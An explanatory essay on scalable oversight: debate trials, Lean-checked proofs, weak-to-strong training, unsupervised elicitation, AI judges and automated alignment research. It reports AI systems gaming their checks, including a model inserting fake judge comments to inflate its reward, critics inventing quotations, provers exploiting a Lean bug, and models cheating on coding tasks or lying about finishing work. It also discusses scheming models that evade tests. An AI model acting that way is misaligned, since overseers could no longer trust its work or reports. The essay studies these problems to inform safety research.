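Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on debates that differed in style. Debate can improve on a person's first guess even if rhetoric still affects the verdict.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two effects add up. Debate raises judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, and slanted rhetoric gives the side that uses it an 8.6-point advantage. Judges would then be right about 66 per cent of the time if only the honest side used it, and about 49 per cent if only the dishonest side did. In the second case, debate would still improve accuracy, but by only about half as much as it does without slanted rhetoric. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel.

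The subjects of the debates probably mattered too. In all ten science topics, the true position was that some technology or discovery existed, so the honest debater could name something the judge might remember, such as the Concorde. In the mysteries, judges had nothing to recognise and had to work out who was guilty from two selective accounts of the same evidence. Style may influence judges more when they have so little else to go on.

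Neither trial shows what happens when debaters learn from the verdicts. Training would reward both sides for any style that wins. If slanted rhetoric helped true and false claims equally, debates might become longer and fuller of jargon without becoming less accurate. The danger is greater if it helps false claims more, which could happen because only an honest debater can win on the evidence. Measuring this would take a trial with many more than four stories that compares each style's effect on the honest and dishonest sides.

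### The trials compared

The table shows the main results. The percentages are shares of correct answers unless it says otherwise.

| Trial | Task | Human judges | Comparison | Result with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation Bias*, conversation | Law, medicine and Lojban | 192 online workers | 55% alone, 75% for the model | 71% |
| *Confirmation Bias*, web research | Similar subjects | 106 freelancers | 73% without AI, 75% for the model | 73% with a research list, 74% without |
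| Jain and colleagues | Accuracy of AI-written sentences | Several online workers per sentence | 80.6% for people, 87.7% for the AI | 89.3% with divided work, 91.3% with evidence too |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | Little-known science | 92 online workers | 41.3% before | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | Little-known science | 80 online workers | 51.3% before | 48.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective mysteries | 369 online workers | The same debates with the slant on the other side | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the slanted side |

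Whether help appears to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. People who talked to a model or read a debate improved on their own first answers. Improving on an AI system that is usually right is much harder, and only Jain and colleagues managed it, by finding the cases where their system was weak and giving people only those cases. Carro and colleagues did not compare their judges with the answers Claude would have given if asked directly. That comparison would be the more demanding test for a developer who could simply use Claude's answers.

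All of these trials used questions that experts could settle and AI systems with a limited advantage over the judges. The model in the first trial was 20 percentage points more accurate than unaided people, but it was still wrong on a quarter of the questions, and many people exposed its errors just by asking twice. A system far stronger than its judge might make fewer mistakes and not contradict itself when it made them. None of the systems had been trained on these judges' verdicts, so none had a chance to learn the judges' particular weaknesses.

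Every question in these trials had a gold answer. For a question without one, such as whether a railway will still be worth its cost in sixty years, researchers could measure only whether AI help made people agree more or feel more certain. But in the experiment with GPT-4, people became more certain of its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

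## Training without human answers to the hard questions

If people judge a hard question badly even with help, a developer may be able to train a system without asking them. A program can check some answers. A system might learn from easy questions and apply what it learns to hard ones, or get its feedback from another AI system. Or it might recognise that it doesn't know the answer and leave things as they are. Each of these plans leaves people fewer hard questions to answer but still relies on their judgment somewhere.

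### Letting a program check the answer

When developers train a model with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's replies instead of a human rater, and it gives no extra reward for length or confidence. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and gives a reward of 1 if every output matches and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, it compares the model's final answer with a reference answer.

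These checks work only if someone already knows the right outputs, but proof checkers don't have this limitation. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. A model can therefore earn a reward for proving something nobody knew, even if no one has read the proof.

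OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how well this can work. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so its focus at a typical moment is much weaker than at its sharpest. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day. A computer can check a Lean proof, so nobody had to find it persuasive for it to count as correct. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the new results.

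Mechanical checking also catches mistakes that human experts miss. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* describes how Axiom Math used AI to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Such translation has also become faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

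### Who checks the statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five collections of problems that developers use to test theorem-proving models for such mismatches. Some come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2 / 0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Other statements left out a necessary condition. One had contradictory assumptions, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

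Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. A machine could certify the defect in 398 cases. Many of the problems are copies of one another and some warnings are false alarms, so these figures are not error rates.

AI systems do not always detect that a statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to put statistical learning theory into Lean, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements.

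On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the results without Lean proofs, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some "could have issues".

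Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes much less work than checking a proof. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement has nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. The reader of those nine lines still has to know what the theorem should say and which claims it leaves out. In December OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres, together with a Lean proof that at least one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. But as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the papers also claim that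 infinitely many such spheres exist, which the formal theorem does not cover.

In mathematics, then, people can replace a judgment they would make badly with a shorter one they make fairly well. Few other subjects allow this. A program can calculate the average journey time on a tram network, but somebody has to decide how much journey time matters compared with cost and noise, and they can't use a proof checker to decide that.

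Even ordinary code is hard to specify completely. If a developer wants a program that sorts a list but tests only whether the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Training tends to produce models that exploit such gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success without a proper check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

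### Training on easy questions

Where no program can check the answer, developers may have to rely on generalisation from questions that people judge well. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this that they called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model, standing in for a human supervisor, labelled a set of questions. The researchers then trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of its potential it reached:

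share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold answers − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model reaches 72 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on gold answers, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the 2023 work as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities.

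A student can outdo its teacher in this way if it already partly knows the right answers, and if using that knowledge is simpler than copying the teacher's mistakes. But as with the barred 7s, a student can still learn a mistake that its teacher makes regularly. A weak model's mistakes may also be less regular than people's, or regular in other ways, so success with one kind of supervisor is only modest evidence about the other.

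The researchers could calculate the recovered share only because they had gold answers. On a hard question, a developer can see that the model does well on the easy training task but has to guess how well it does on the task that matters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of developers who want a model to design experiments that reveal whether an AI system is honest, and who train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not measure honesty, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without learning to recognise honesty.

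Some people expect that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually improve models on uncheckable ones. How well models write is weak evidence for this, because people can judge writing quite well, and training on their ratings would explain the success at least as easily. Stronger evidence would be a model improving at a task that people judge badly, but someone would still need a way to know that it had improved.

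### Training without any labels

Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model to report what it knows without human labels, by relying on properties that true answers should have. One such property is consistency. A method called CCS adds "yes" to a claim and then "no", and looks inside the model for a pattern of activity that gives the two versions opposite scores. If p is the score for the version with "yes" and q the score for the version with "no", both between 0 and 1, training minimises

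(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which leave the question undecided, give 0.25.

Other properties besides truth fit this description. A pattern that tracks whether a political liberal would agree with the claim would also give 0.9 to one version and 0.1 to the other. Both patterns get the same total, so the formula doesn't favour the one that tracks truth.

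*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research programmes, tested how often such mix-ups happen. The researchers compared several unsupervised methods with methods trained on an easy task (which of two numbers is larger), and with new methods that combined the two approaches or pooled many detectors. They made the tasks difficult in three ways and used gold labels for scoring.

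- They used data with a conspicuous feature other than truth. On a set of political claims, most methods found the speaker's political leaning, although the prompt asked for the truth.
- They made the training examples lopsided. On sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, the unsupervised methods already did poorly when half the examples were safe, and often did worse when 99 or 100 per cent were.
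- They mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer, where a good method should be unsure. Many methods were as confident about the opinions as about the maths, or more so.

In the last test, one method had the model label examples, then showed it those labels and asked it to label again, over several rounds. The model ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

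The new methods sometimes did better, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. They did not test weak-to-strong methods. More capable models may represent truth more distinctly, but a developer would still need gold answers to find out. Without them, a failure like the one with the liberal answers would go unnoticed.

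### Debate training with an AI judge

AI judges can read far more answers than people can, and a developer can improve them by adding a critic. The trials of debate with human judges left open what happens when the debaters learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026, with an AI model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI system in place of the human raters.)

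In their baseline, a model they call Alice solved a maths problem, and a weaker model, the judge, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward, r, was the share of votes that said it was right. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, read the solution and wrote a critique before the vote, and received 1 − r. The same model learned to play both Alice and Bob, and the judge never changed. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

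In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy began to fall. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and the judge's written assessments later shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

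Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The lasting accuracy is the more useful result, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training the baseline. Some of the difference may come from slower training, because the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

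Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what debate training does by default. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents Bob from properly explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Adding a rebuttal by Alice helped the judge and improved Alice's accuracy, even though much of the rebuttal consisted of capital letters and accusations. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but critics increasingly fooled the judge.

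Untrained debaters help some judges too. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts and made it accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a critic that is no better than the judge at the task has little to offer.

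### What the AI judge relies on

An AI judge still needs some standard of a good answer. In these experiments, the judge's instructions were to decide whether an answer was correct, and it had learned enough maths or programming to be right fairly often. To decide whether a surgeon was negligent, an AI judge would have to rely on the views of people in its training data, human ratings, and whatever principles its developers wrote down. If those views share a mistake, the judge will probably make it too.

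A good critic could point out the mistake, but Kenton and colleagues found that knowing the truth and getting a judge to accept it are different skills. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded him for matching the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. These tests were in maths, where a critic can point to a faulty line. The researchers expect judges to have more trouble telling a persuasive argument from a sound one on subjects without an objective check.

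Developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, so that people directly supervise only the first. This could work well if debate lets each judge correct some of the mistakes it inherited. Otherwise, a mistake in the first generation's standard for a good answer passes to later generations, and judges that resemble the models they supervise would have difficulty detecting it.

### Declining to answer

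Perhaps a system can be safe without knowing the right answer. Whenever it is unsure, it could use Irving and Askell's fallback of doing nothing or referring the question back to people. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they argue that if a powerful AI system does nothing, the world is roughly where it would have been without one. That may be worse than the best the system could have done, but people have coped with it so far.

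The system first has to recognise that it doesn't know. Developers can train this with a simple scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong one. A system that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (k + 1)

With k = 3 the system should answer when it is more than 75 per cent sure, and with k = 9 when it is more than 90 per cent sure. Somebody has to choose k, which means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and somebody has to mark the answers. If raters mark the answers to hard questions, p becomes the probability that a rater will approve. The system then learns to answer when it predicts that it will convince raters, and to stay silent when it predicts that its answer would be right but unconvincing. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested do not solve this problem,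 since many of them assigned high confidence to political opinions.

Doing nothing also sometimes has consequences. If a system that manages a city's traffic can't tell whether a cracked bridge is safe, it has to either leave the bridge open and risk a collapse or close it and delay ambulances until an engineer arrives. Inaction is a more plausible fallback for long-term safety, because a company can usually postpone the release of a new system. But as people come to depend on powerful AI, inaction becomes less like returning to a world without it. If an AI system has assigned a hospital's beds for years and suddenly stops one night, that does not restore the routines the hospital had before.

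Leaving the matter to people avoids the worst errors of a system that acts too quickly, and it gives people time to consult experts. But it still relies on their answers to the hard question, which are unreliable.

### Fuzzy tasks in alignment research

Many developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to align their successors. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the AI Security Institute give a six-step argument that this could go badly wrong even if the systems are not trying to sabotage the work.

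1. Before releasing a new system, developers need an estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. The estimate has to be low, and it has to be accurate.
2. To produce it, researchers have to do fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, and human judgment of some of these tasks is systematically flawed.
3. AI systems that learn from this judgment will therefore make systematic errors that reviewers do not notice.
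4. Such errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Researchers can't safely wait for experience to expose them, because releasing a scheming system could be catastrophic.
6. Developers therefore need to train systems that do these tasks well the first time, and neither generalisation nor scalable oversight can yet ensure this.

A fuzzy task can be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but almost everyone can tell whether it is one. It is much harder to judge how well the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a powerful one, because researchers can't safely put the powerful model in a position to do serious harm. Even routine work involves such judgments. Researchers who automate the search for bad behaviour still have to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous ones.

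For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs by AI models, and an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. These examples show that models produce misleading work, but are weaker evidence about errors that reviewers would miss, since reviewers found these.

The fourth step rests partly on training's tendency to favour flaws that reviewers overlook, and partly on differences between AI systems and people. An AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not look for it. AI systems can also write more than people have time to check, and later systems may use arguments that nobody can follow. All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured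 how AI systems and people compare on these points. Human researchers make undetected errors too, and a reviewer could learn to check file names.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues' main example of a hard fuzzy task is combining evidence. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

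Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose the developers start with a 20 per cent probability that the system is scheming, and that an honest system would pass all ten papers' tests. If the shared theory is right, a scheming system has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test. If it is wrong, a scheming system passes every time. Each paper allows for a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and correctly reports that a scheming system would pass its test with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 55 per cent. The system passes all ten. The probability that a scheming system would do so is

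- 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, if the developers treat the papers as independent
- 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, if they take the shared theory into account

With the first figure, the probability of scheming falls from 20 per cent to 0.06 per cent, and with the second it falls only to 2.5 per cent. The developers' estimate is too low by a factor of about 40, though no paper contains a mistake. Ninety more papers of the same kind would lower the probability only to 2.4 per cent. A developer who saw an estimate of 2.5 per cent might well postpone the release, but would have no reason to after seeing 0.06 per cent. The option of doing nothing therefore protects people only if someone notices the shared assumption.

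The link between the papers is easy to notice in this example because all ten name their theory. Other links are harder to see. The AI systems that wrote the papers may share training data or a reward model, and the people who reviewed them may share a bias. Three papers can even be dependent as a group when every pair of them is independent. Developers could ask an AI system to pick a few key papers and combine only those, but then they would have to trust its choice.

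Bowkis and colleagues argue that scalable oversight does not yet solve this problem, because methods such as debate mostly assume that people's judgments about the parts of a question are straightforward to combine. The criticism is fair for debates that break a claim into a chain of deductions, but less so for prover-estimator debate, where the estimator could give a low probability to ten reassuring papers all being right if it already knew the papers were linked.

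### Whether science would correct the errors

Science has progressed for centuries even though scientists have often judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment research might likewise progress even if ten of its papers rely on a bad assumption.

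Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected many such mistakes, but think it works much better in some fields than in others. Physicists can usually test a hypothesis and try again if it fails, but psychologists often can't test theirs conclusively, so mistakes in psychology last longer. In alignment research, the decisive test may be releasing the system, and if the system was scheming, researchers may have no chance to revise their theory.

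Still, the reply from science holds for many errors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because models tend to write down what they intend or act in obviously deceptive ways. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. If a mistaken theory causes visible and limited failures in one generation of systems, researchers can abandon it before the next.

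The reply doesn't work for mistakes that have no visible effect until a system can hide its goals or do lasting damage. The number of such mistakes depends on whether dangerous behaviour first appears in systems too weak to get away with it, and nobody knows whether it will. If it does, researchers will have failures to learn from, but if it doesn't, a long record of safe releases would look much the same whether the theory behind them was right or wrong.

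Researchers can get some of the benefit of trial and error without releasing anything. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended, then comparing the systems' conclusions with the known results. This would show how often the systems misjudge evidence and whether human reviewers notice, at least on questions researchers have settled.
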